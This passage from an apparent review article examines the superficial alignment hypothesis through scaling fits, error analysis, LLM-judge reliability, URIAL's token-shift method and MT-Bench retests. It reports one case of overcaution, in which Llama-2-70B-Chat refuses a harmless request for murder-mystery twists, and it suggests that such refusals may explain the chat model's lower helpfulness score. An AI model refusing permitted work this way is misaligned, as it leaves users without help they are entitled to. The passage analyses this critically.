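| Instructions (Conifer) | 11.90 | 46% | 56% | × 1.21 |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 21.12 | 38% | 43% | × 1.12 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 23.43 | 33% | 36% | × 1.10 |

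Maths accuracy is still rising at 1,000 examples and at the 7,500 in the full GSM8K training set, where the curve gives 62%. But returns diminish quickly, because each further gain of about a third requires ten times the data. For coding, a developer who goes from 1,000 to 10,000 examples can expect only about four more points.

The formula summarises a few measurements and can't hold indefinitely, because the maths curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. Each curve is fitted to five or six training-set sizes at most, and a logarithmic curve might fit about as well. For SubQA, the formula gives 28% at 1,000 examples, while the direct comparison with LIMA's demonstrations found 36%, a sign of how noisy a 100-question test is.

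Two results support Zhou and colleagues. First, the content of the examples can matter more than their number. On the fitted curves, 1,000 examples from Conifer produce a higher IFEval score than 10,000 from Dolly, and only Conifer's prompts contain detailed constraints like those in the test. Second, the base model matters a lot. The fits for different model sizes imply that Llama-3-70B would reach 64% on GSM8K after 500 examples, slightly more than Llama-3-8B would after 7,500. Gudibande and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about larger base models in their work with imitation data.

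Every fitted $b$ is greater than 1, so every curve flattens as examples are added. The constants therefore don't support the researchers' description of the larger models as improving at an increasing rate.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what the extra examples taught, the researchers collected the wrong answers that Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B gave as base models and after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full sets. GPT-4o labelled each wrong answer for format errors (departing from the layout in the training examples), reasoning errors and, for maths, arithmetic errors. An answer could have more than one kind of error.

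Format errors fell sharply within the first 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall with more data. The 100-example model's answers had the right layout even when they were wrong, so someone who glanced at them might think the model had learned the task.

The researchers also report that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 for maths and 0.99 for multi-step questions) than with format errors (0.93 and 0.83). These figures add little because they come from only a few training-set sizes and reasoning errors make up a large part of the total. The difference in timing is more convincing, since a skill that levels off by 100 examples can't explain later gains.

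That timing also helps to interpret the 32-point gap in maths accuracy between the LIMA-tuned and task-tuned models. The LIMA-tuned model was not tuned on the layout with four hash marks, so if the scoring program looked for a number after those marks, it would have counted some correct answers as wrong. A model tuned on 100 maths examples has mostly learned the layout, and its fitted accuracy is 36%. Format could therefore explain much of the gap between 14.7% and 36%, but it is a poor explanation for the further 12 points gained between 100 and 1,000 examples. If scoring errors hid a true accuracy above 31% for the LIMA-tuned model, the percentages would also no longer prove that GPT-4o, the judge, had ever preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

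Even the later gains might not reflect new ability. GPT-4o's format label covers only the visible layout, but the examples also demonstrate a method, such as splitting a problem into small questions and doing one calculation at a time. A model that already had the necessary skill could solve more problems by using that method consistently. The researchers allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". They tested every model without worked examples in its prompt. Adding a few to the LIMA-tuned model's prompt would show how much demonstrating the method there narrows the gap.

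To check whether Llama-3-8B had memorised GSM8K's test questions during pretraining, the researchers tested it on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems. Its accuracy there also rose with the number of training examples.

### A test with 100 recent facts

The hypothesis also concerns knowledge, so the researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. Each event had a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a multi-step one, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus). They compared the base model with a version that had learned from SubQA questions to recall a relevant fact and then reason from it. They gave each model the new information either through further fine-tuning or by including the relevant event in the prompt.

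| How the model received the event | Base, direct | Base, multi-step | SubQA-tuned, direct | SubQA-tuned, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| In the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The researchers conclude that training on reasoning helps a model to absorb new knowledge and use it. Their results with the event in the prompt support the claim about using knowledge. Adding the event to the prompt raised multi-step accuracy by 44 points for the SubQA-tuned model and by 22 for the base model. With the event in the prompt, a version tuned on LIMA's demonstrations scored 48% on the multi-step questions, compared with 71% for the SubQA-tuned model. This comparison favours the SubQA examples because they were more numerous and had the same form as the test.

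The evidence on absorbing facts through fine-tuning is weaker. Fine-tuning on the events raised multi-step accuracy by 28 points for the SubQA-tuned model and 25 for the base model, and a 3-point difference is negligible with only 100 questions. The direct questions don't provide better evidence because they were also the prompts in the fine-tuning data, so a model could answer them by repeating memorised answers.

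Missing knowledge only partly explains the base model's low scores. Even with the answer in its prompt, it answered only 49% of the direct questions correctly. The SubQA-tuned model got 32% of them right before it was given any of the new facts, four times the base model's rate. It may have guessed well, or some of the facts may have been predictable from older ones. Either way, its training had made it better at answering without including information about the events.

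Fine-tuning gave both models some facts they could use in a further step of reasoning, so post-training can add knowledge. Adding 100 facts is still consistent with Zhou and colleagues' claim that models learn "almost entirely" in pretraining.

### What "saturation" has to do with the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* restates the hypothesis as three claims: models acquire all their knowledge in pretraining, post-training teaches no new capabilities, and a small number of examples can "saturate" performance on a task. These claims are stricter than the original hypothesis, which held only that a small set of examples could "sufficiently" tune a model.

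Maths accuracy kept rising beyond 1,000 examples, which refutes the claim about saturation but is weaker evidence about where the ability came from. The researchers call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", which is reasonable for the broad version. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have since answered the saturation argument formally, and it has been tested on stronger base models using sets of about 1,000 long worked solutions. Developers can draw a firmer practical conclusion, since LIMA's demonstrations left Llama-3-8B poor at grade-school maths, as measured by GSM8K, and the same number of maths examples made it much better.

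### Whether newer judges make the same mistake

Judge models have become much better at finding the correct answer in a pair. In Tan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o chose it in 57% of all 350 pairs, which also cover general knowledge, logic puzzles and code. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 81%. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same pairs in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, but they showed each pair in only one order, whereas Tan and colleagues had required consistent verdicts in both orders. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 93%, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 72%.

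RM-Bench is a closer parallel to the GSM8K result. It has correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the benchmark's hard pairs set a plainer correct answer against a more elaborate incorrect one. Li and colleagues compared three judges on 500 of its prompts. GPT-6 Astra was right 91.8% of the time when the styles matched and 90.1% on the hard pairs. JEV, a fast commercial judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning, fell from 85.4% to 76.6%. Skywork-Reward-V2, an openly available reward model, got 70.6% of the hard pairs right. Style barely misled the strongest judge, but the cheaper ones still made the mistake often. However, RM-Bench uses different problems and answers, so GPT-6 Astra's result doesn't show exactly how it would judge the LIMA-tuned model's maths.

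Written reasoning can make a weak judge less accurate. In one test from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 64% of answers when shown only the answers and 94% when also shown the reasoning behind them. Its agreement with the truth fell from 55% to 41%.

Strong judges have trouble with long or unusual reasoning too, and style is not always the cause. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 62.5% of the faulty steps in difficult solutions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 answers by real students that a judge had badly misgraded. When the researchers rewrote the answers in a standard style but kept the students' logic, the judge still badly misgraded 89% of them.

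False statements may be hardest to detect in ordinary prose, which is closer to what LIMA's test prompts asked for. Li and colleagues had judges look for false statements in 200 general responses without any reference text. People had labelled half of the responses as containing false statements. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its average stated confidence was 96%. Faulty labels may explain part of the low agreement, since the team found many in another part of the same dataset.

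## URIAL: prompting an untuned model with three examples

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so when a tuned model does well, it is hard to tell what the base model could already do. In-context learning avoids this problem by leaving the weights unchanged. Lin and colleagues used it to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. They first compared base models with their tuned versions token by token and concluded that tuning mostly changes style. They then wrote URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment), a prompt with three examples that makes a base model answer like an assistant. With this prompt, two of their three base models scored higher than tuned versions of the same models.

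### Comparing two models token by token

The team calls a difference between the two models' predictions a *token distribution shift*, and measures it in four steps:

1. The tuned model answers a prompt, always choosing the token it considers most probable.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the prompt and everything the tuned model has written so far.
3. The base model gives every possible next token a probability, and the researchers find the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.
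4. They label the position *unshifted* if the rank is 1, *marginal* if it is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if it is lower.

Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of models in this way. The figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat are averages over 1,000 prompts.

| Base model | Tuned version | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat (SFT and RLHF) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
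| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B v1.5 (SFT) | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct (SFT) | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

92.2% of the chat model's tokens were among Llama-2-7B's top three predictions. Vicuna, which was tuned from the same base model without RLHF, differed from the base model less often. The two tuned models were also trained on different data, so RLHF may not explain the difference between them.

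### A position in an answer about Superman

One of the test prompts asks who created the Superman cartoon character. The chat model thanks the user for asking, names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and calls them "two American comic book artists and writers". Just before the word "artists", the two models gave these probabilities to the next token:

| Next token | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
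| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| cre (the start of a word such as "creators") | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |
| authors | 6.0% | 2.8% |

The chat model produced "artists", which the base model ranked third, so the position is marginal. The base model would have produced "writers", to which the chat model gave almost as high a probability as "artists", so a disagreement between the two models can be trivial.

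Many agreements are also trivial. The models' vocabulary splits "Siegel" into "Sie" and "gel", and 1938 into four digits. After "Jerry Sie", almost any competent model will continue with "gel". Such positions raise the share of unshifted tokens without showing much about alignment. A useful baseline would be how often an unrelated model of similar size agrees with the chat model.

The measure also uses only ranks, so a token in third place makes the position marginal whether its probability is 13%, as here, or well under 1%.

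### What tuning changed

The frequently shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. They include "Hello", "Thank", "Great", "However" and "Rem", the start of "Remember", which often introduces a closing reminder. Others, such as "sorry", "cannot" and the start of "apologize", belong to refusals and warnings. Factual tokens were more often unshifted. When a user asked which breed of dog is smallest, the base model agreed with the chat model on "Chihuahua" and on details of the dog's weight and length. The base model could write the answer fluently when given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

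The end-of-text token tops the lists for all three pairs. This fits the earlier observation that base models ramble, but the test's set-up may partly explain it. The base model's prompt placed the answer after an opening quotation mark, so the model would tend to produce a closing one before ending the text.

Some of the shifts towards warnings and refusals may also come from the set-up and not from training. In the Superman example, the chat model's input included Llama-2's standard instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, while the base model's contained only the question and a plain template. In that respect, the 7.8% could overstate the effect of tuning.

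Shifts also became less common later in an answer. The base model's average rank for the chosen token fell below 5 soon after the fifth token, and its average probability for the chosen token came close to 1 by the end. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) found a similar decline in shifts between a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

Lin and colleagues take the decline as further evidence that alignment is superficial, but some decline would be likely even if it weren't. By the fiftieth token, the base model's context contains a friendly greeting and half a numbered list written by the chat model, and in-context learning alone would lead the base model to continue in the same way. The decline shows that a base model can keep up an assistant's style once the style is in place, which is also the idea behind URIAL, but not that the base model would have started that way.

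The method in *Nudging* (2024) gives the style interpretation some support. It lets a large base model write until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, inserts a word from a small tuned model, and lets the base model continue. The design relies on the observations that a base model's uncertainty predicts where it will disagree with its tuned version, and that tuned models of different sizes tend to agree at those positions. If a small model can supply these words, most of them probably don't require much knowledge.

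### How a few tokens can change an answer

In the token analysis, whenever the base model would have chosen a different token from the chat model, the researchers substitute the chat model's token before going on to the next position. The base model therefore never writes an answer of its own, and the 77.7% is how often it agrees with the chat model when every earlier difference has been corrected.

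Without those corrections, the two answers would soon diverge. If disagreements were independent and spread evenly, a base model that always chose its top-ranked token would match the chat model's first ten tokens only about 8% of the time (0.777 to the tenth power). The disagreements actually cluster near the start, so the answers would usually diverge even sooner. Many differences would be as harmless as "writers" in place of "artists", but one early token can change what the whole answer is about.

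In one of the paper's case studies, a user asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70B-Chat began with "I cannot suggest", warned that murder mysteries can cause discomfort, and proposed a scavenger hunt. The base model with the URIAL prompt offered ten twists. GPT-4 rated the chat model's answer 1 out of 5 for helpfulness and the base model's answer 5. "Cannot" is one of the frequently shifted tokens, which the team counts as stylistic or safety-related, but whether to answer a question is more than a matter of style.

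In the other case, the models were asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that it had not, while the base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name, Meta Platforms. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the model forget what it had learned in pretraining. If so, tuning changed the content of the answer, starting with its first word, "No". A count of shifted tokens would weigh this word the same as a changed greeting.

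In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team directly measured the effect of changing a few tokens. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. While one model solved a maths problem, the other chose the next token wherever their predictions differed by more than a set amount. The results below are for two training methods, SimpleRL and DAPO, on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

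| Model writing most of the solution | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 3.9% (about 38 per solution) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 5.0% (about 29) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 7.8% (about 280) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 10.1% (about 173) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

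Changing 4% to 10% of the tokens was enough to add or remove the whole benefit of training. The tokens swapped in from the base model mostly looked reasonable, but they still made the solutions go wrong. What a model can do can therefore change a lot even when only a small share of its tokens change.

These results also cast doubt on the boundary between marginal and shifted positions. Where the two models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Lin and colleagues' method would label most of these positions unshifted or marginal, although they include the ones that decided whether the solution was right.

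The Qwen team comes closer to the superficial alignment hypothesis, arguing that training steers the model towards lines of reasoning that the base model could already have followed. That is plausible, since the base model did solve some problems and already assigned high probability to most of the right tokens. But it needed the trained model to determine which of several likely tokens to choose, and where. Knowing that is arguably the skill itself, just as a weak chess player may have the best move on a shortlist of three at every turn and still lose by choosing the wrong one.

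The experiment used reinforcement learning on maths, so it provides little direct evidence about training for chat. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the same base model changed its predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applies Lin and colleagues' three categories to models trained to reason with the help of code, also found larger changes from SFT than from reinforcement learning. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. These figures are close to those for Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct, although the training was meant to teach reasoning rather than a chat style, so the shares alone can't show which of the two a model was trained for.

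*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tests a base model given only the part of alignment that the paper classes as superficial. That part was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the model still trailed the fully aligned one on grade-school maths and TruthfulQA.

### The prompt

URIAL tests the hypothesis without relying on a tuned model's text. Its prompt contains general instructions, three example questions with answers, and then the user's question. The instructions and examples total 1,011 tokens (671 words) and stay the same for every question, so a developer can process them once and store the result. The developer can also add earlier turns of the conversation as further examples.

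The instructions, adapted from those supplied with Llama-2-Chat, describe a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. They ask for well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone, forbid false or harmful content, and allow the assistant to turn down controversial questions. The three examples are:

- **A request for the best way to torture a friend who stole money.** The answer sympathises, declines, and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft.
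- **A question from a "detective" about getting a confession without violating a suspect's rights.** The answer lists six techniques and warns against coercion.
- **A question about common types of renewable energy.** The answer describes five types and invites further questions.

The answers in URIAL's examples are restyled. An ordinary example might answer the energy question with a bare list of five names, while the URIAL version opens with a greeting, gives each item a number, a heading and a sentence or two of detail, and ends with a short summary. The team chose this style after observing that people often disliked even error-free answers if they were plain, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote more structured and engaging ones.

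Like Alpaca, URIAL needs no feedback data of its own but still benefits indirectly from RLHF, because the researchers learned what a popular answer looks like partly from RLHF-trained assistants. Still, three examples can convey a striking amount of that style. Later work on the hypothesis treats a prompt like this as a very short program.

### A test with 1,000 instructions

To evaluate URIAL, the team built *just-eval-instruct*, a set of 1,000 prompts. Of these, 42% come from AlpacaEval, 30% from LIMA's test set and 8% from MT-Bench. The remaining 20% are malicious requests from two safety collections. GPT-4 labeled about 38% of the prompts as asking for information and 25% as involving reasoning.

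Judge models scored each answer individually rather than comparing it with another answer. On the 800 ordinary prompts, GPT-4 gave scores from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, with a short reason for each. ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 malicious requests for safety. The overall score is the average of the six scores. According to Lin and colleagues' published code, the judges were the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

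Human reviewers approved 94.1% of a sample of the reasons GPT-4 gave for its judgments, and people's choices between pairs of answers matched the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time. These figures are reassuring, but GPT-4 had no reference text to check facts against, so its factuality score doesn't measure accuracy.

The six aspects the judges scored also closely match URIAL's instructions, which are to give answers that are helpful, well structured, detailed, engaging, safe and free of false content. This may be why Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 4.85 for engagement, above the 4.62 GPT-4 gave its own answers. A fairer comparison would have given the tuned models the same instructions on structure, detail and an engaging tone.

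### Scores for three base models

The overall scores below compare each base model under URIAL with tuned versions of the same model. Both versions of Llama-2-70B ran in a compressed, four-bit form.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (Llama-2-Chat, RLHF); 4.46 (Vicuna, SFT) |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (Mistral-Instruct, SFT) |
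| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (Llama-2-Chat, RLHF) |

URIAL greatly improved on the plain template, which only marks where the question ends and the answer begins. It differed much less from the tuned models, by 0.07 to 0.19 points, scoring higher in some comparisons and lower in others. Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT and RLHF "may not be as crucial for alignment as previously believed" when the base model is well pretrained, at least for the kinds of request they tested.

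URIAL's 0.07-point lead with Llama-2-70B is hard to interpret because both scores are so close to the maximum. For clarity, URIAL scored 4.95 and the chat model 4.92. The largest gap was 0.22 points in helpfulness, where URIAL scored 4.72 and the chat model 4.50. Over 800 prompts, that gap adds up to 176 points. If the chat model refused 44 harmless requests and scored 1 each time, while URIAL scored 5, those refusals would account for the whole gap. The murder mystery was one such refusal, but the paper doesn't give the total. The lead may therefore show that Meta made this chat model too cautious, rather than that RLHF adds little in general.

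Length is unlikely to explain the Llama-2-70B result, since the URIAL answers averaged 171 words and the chat model's averaged 258. For Mistral-7B, the URIAL answers were 20% longer than the tuned model's, so a judge's preference for length could have contributed to the 0.19-point lead. That lead is also over one particular tuned model, and a prompted base model that beats a badly tuned version may lose to a better one. Fine-tuning can make a model worse. The researchers cite earlier work in which tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on machine-written instructions lowered its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3.

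### The weaker base model

The result reverses for Llama-2-7B, and its scores show where the prompt did worse. The third column below is calculated from the published scores and excludes safety.

| Llama-2-7B with | Overall | Other five aspects | Safety | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain template | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Three plain examples | 3.18 | 3.42 | 1.97 | 87 |
| Three retrieved examples | 3.72 | 4.03 | 2.17 | 157 |
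| URIAL, three examples | 4.33 | 4.34 | 4.29 | 200 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.37 | 4.25 | 4.97 | 179 |
| Fine-tuning and RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 4.47 | 4.36 | 5.00 | 247 |
| Fine-tuning (Vicuna) | 4.46 | 4.43 | 4.60 | 185 |

Safety accounts for about 90% of the chat model's lead over URIAL. The two are nearly equal on the other five aspects, and URIAL scores higher for helpfulness, at 4.22 to 4.10. Vicuna, by contrast, leads URIAL on helpfulness, with a score of 4.43, and on factuality and depth. For this base model, supervised fine-tuning seems to have added something useful that the prompt did not.

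The retrieved examples came from a collection of about 800,000 instructions and responses. For each test question, a search program picked the three most similar instructions. URIAL's fixed examples scored higher, even though most had nothing to do with the question. The researchers conclude that well-written examples in the right style work better than relevant ones. This evidence is incomplete because URIAL also added the general instructions. Testing those instructions with the plain examples would show how much of the gain came from style.

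The results with a single example suggest that the instructions matter a good deal. This version kept only the question about renewable energy, so it contained no refusal, but Llama-2-70B's safety score still rose from 1.50 with the plain template to 4.88. The base model must already have learned from pretraining how an assistant declines a harmful request, and a description of such an assistant was nearly enough to make it do so. This is some of the best evidence in the paper for the hypothesis.

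Eight examples raised Llama-2-7B's safety score further, but its scores on all the other aspects fell. The five added examples covered mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety. Mistral-7B scored 4.64 with a different set of three examples and 4.63 with the original set, so its score doesn't seem to depend on one lucky choice of questions.

Because URIAL is the same for every model, it can also be used to compare base models directly, which is one of the uses its designers propose. The overall score rises from 4.33 for Llama-2-7B to 4.63 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 for Llama-2-70B. That range of 0.41 points is about twice the largest difference between URIAL and a tuned version of the same model, so in this test the choice of base model mattered more than the choice between prompting and tuning.

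### People's choices between pairs of answers

Lin and colleagues also showed people pairs of answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts from the set and let them choose either answer or call the two the same.

| Base model | Prefer URIAL | Prefer the tuned version | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.0% | 8.9% (Mistral-Instruct) | 71.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 16.5% | 8.4% (Llama-2-Chat) | 75.1% |

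With ties excluded, URIAL's win rate is 69% for Mistral-7B and 66% for Llama-2-70B. Counting each tie as half a win for each side lowers the rates to 56% and 54%. The second pair represents the result better, because people saw no difference in nearly three-quarters of cases. In LIMA's preference test, only a fifth to a quarter of the comparisons were ties.

If each of the 100 prompts counts as one comparison, the formula used earlier for LIMA's leads gives a rough 95% interval of about 1 to 21 points for URIAL's 11-point lead with Mistral-7B, and about −2 to 18 points for its 8-point lead with Llama-2-70B. People's choices are consistent with GPT-4's small preference for URIAL, but for Llama-2-70B they are also consistent with no preference. There were no human comparisons for Llama-2-7B, the base model whose tuned versions scored higher than URIAL.

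Even a tie would have been notable, because contractors in the InstructGPT study had clearly preferred the RLHF model to prompted GPT-3. Prompting may have done so much better this time because Llama-2-70B had far more pretraining than GPT-3, or because the URIAL prompt was written with the style of later assistants in mind.

### Coding, mathematics and agents

Lin and colleagues write that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents, which are models that carry out tasks over several steps. They do not recommend replacing SFT and RLHF with URIAL everywhere. Their scores are consistent with this, since the open models, prompted or tuned, score lower than OpenAI's on coding, maths and scientific topics. They do not test whether further tuning would close those gaps.

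The paper's example conversation shows a related weakness. Llama-2-7B with URIAL gave a user a usable recipe for a Bloody Mary and stayed on topic over four turns. When the user wanted the drink to be more special, it suggested beef broth as a different type of tomato juice. Asked to name the new drink, it replied in the format of a good assistant, with ten numbered suggestions, but seven of them were "The Bloody Mary" or that name with another word added.

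URIAL's results show that a strong base model already contains most of what it needs for ordinary chat, as judged by GPT-4 and a small group of people. The superficial alignment hypothesis also covers coding and maths, and the results do not show how much tuning adds there, so they support the hypothesis only in part.

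## The retest of URIAL on a second benchmark

URIAL did well on a test that its designers had assembled, where most scores were close to the maximum. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), who had also tested the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses, tried the prompt on MT-Bench, an established test with harder questions and a follow-up to each one. For seven of the nine base models, the developer's tuned version scored clearly higher than the base model with URIAL, and most of the difference came from the follow-up questions.

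### How MT-Bench scores a conversation

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten two-turn questions for each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and humanities. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A maths question gives the function $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$, which is 0. The follow-up asks for an $x$ at which $f(x)$ is 0, so a model that answered the first part correctly already has a solution, but a wrong first answer stays in the context and is misleading.

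GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing another model's answer. Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores may miss subtle differences and shift if the judge model changes. In 20 judgments on ten maths questions, GPT-4 also accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference solution and three times with one. Small score differences between models mean little, because the same base model with no examples scored 6.61 in one of the retest's experiments and 6.52 in another.

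### Nine base models and their official instruct versions

Zhao and colleagues compared each base model under URIAL with the instruct version that its developer made from it. This avoids the differences in pretraining that complicated LIMA's preference test. They tested nine base models, up from the three that Lin and colleagues had used. The nine include GPT-4-Base, the untuned GPT-4, to which OpenAI gave the team research access.

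The comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF, because each developer used its own mix of data and methods. In the table, a gap is the instruct version's score minus URIAL's, so a negative gap means URIAL scored higher.

| Base model | URIAL, average | Instruct version, average | First-turn gap | Second-turn gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.83 | 6.53 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
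| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | −0.24 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 | −0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.27 | 7.64 | 1.07 | 1.66 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7.71 | 8.52 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.86 | 1.45 | 2.77 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 1.25 | 3.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.13 | 8.00 | 1.32 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 | 1.00 | 3.99 |

URIAL nearly matched the instruct version only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the two base models with which it had outscored the tuned versions in the original study. Across all nine base models, it trailed by an average of 0.84 points on first turns and 2.04 on second turns.

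Results from AI2, the research institute where URIAL was developed, had already shown the weakness on follow-ups. Several of the retest's URIAL scores come from AI2's table. All eleven base models in that table scored 1.0 to 2.4 points lower on the second turn than on the first, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a tuned model, scored only 0.3 lower.

### Stronger base models or better post-training

Zhao and colleagues write that URIAL falls behind "especially with more capable base LLMs", but the table doesn't show a simple relationship between capability and the size of the gap. Mixtral-8x22B had the highest average with URIAL but one of the smaller gaps, while Llama-2-7B had the lowest average but a larger gap.

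Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the instruct version's first-turn score rose from 7.37 to 8.96, while URIAL's rose only from 7.61 to 7.71. Meta may have improved its post-training, or the newer base model may have had more ability that the fixed prompt failed to bring out. The scores can't separate these explanations because Meta changed the base model and the post-training together.

The prompt may also suit some base models better than others. Zhao and colleagues suggest this as one reason for URIAL's lower scores on newer models, which Lin and colleagues did not have when they chose the examples. In a small check, Zhao's team expanded URIAL with three examples that had helped Mistral-7B-v0.2 and tested it on two other base models. First-turn scores rose from 8.28 to 8.58 for Mixtral-8x22B but fell from 5.19 to 5.10 for a long-context version of Llama-2-7B.

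GPT-4's results by category suggest that the prompt was at fault there. These scores average both turns.

| Category | Llama-2-7B with URIAL | GPT-4-Base with URIAL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.60 | 5.98 | 6.80 |
| Coding | 1.65 | 5.55 | 8.55 |
| Reasoning | 3.45 | 6.90 | 9.00 |
| Writing | 6.20 | 6.10 | 9.65 |
| Humanities | 8.08 | 5.93 | 9.95 |

Of the nine base models with URIAL, GPT-4-Base scored highest on maths, coding and reasoning, and lowest on writing, humanities and science. It probably knew at least as much about the humanities as Llama-2-7B, but did not reliably write in the form of a good answer. This is bad for URIAL as a method, but the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict it for a base model that has the knowledge and lacks the right format.

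The Llama-3-70B results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. With URIAL, the base model scored 3.80 on maths and 4.35 on coding, while the instruct version scored 7.35 and 7.85. Post-training may have added some of the ability behind this gap, though a better prompt might have closed part of it.

### Adding follow-ups to the prompt

Each URIAL example contains one question and one answer, so the prompt never shows a follow-up. LIMA's training data also had no follow-ups until Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues. In a later version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tried the equivalent for prompting. They had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to single-turn examples, then put these two-turn examples in the prompt.

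| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Llama-3.1-8B, turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 5.68 | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| URIAL, each example extended to two turns | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and three new two-turn examples | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |
| URIAL and six new two-turn examples | 7.24 | 5.78 | 6.89 | 6.33 |
| None (official instruct version) | 8.06 | 7.21 | 8.27 | 7.73 |

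With three new examples, the second-turn gap for Llama-3.1-8B shrank from 2.42 points to 1.02, about the same as the first-turn gap of 1.05. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two gaps were 0.90 and 0.86. The extra loss on second turns therefore seems to have come from the missing follow-ups, at least for these two models. A gap of about one point remained on each turn, and six examples did no better than three. The team didn't run this test on Llama-3-70B or GPT-4-Base, which had lost the most on second turns.

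Single-turn examples may not only fail to teach follow-ups but also make a model worse at them. Adding the URIAL prompt to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which can already hold a conversation, lowered the model's second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48. One possible reason is that URIAL treats earlier turns as further examples, so a follow-up can look like the next unrelated question in a list. The prompts with new two-turn examples in the table have a heading above each group of examples. Without those headings, the second-turn score with three new examples was 0.3 to 0.4 points lower.

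### The effect of decoding settings

*Decoding settings* determine how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The most important is the temperature, $\tau$. It changes the probability $p_i$ of token $i$ to:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token. The *top-p* setting limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. A *repetition penalty* makes the model less likely to reuse tokens.

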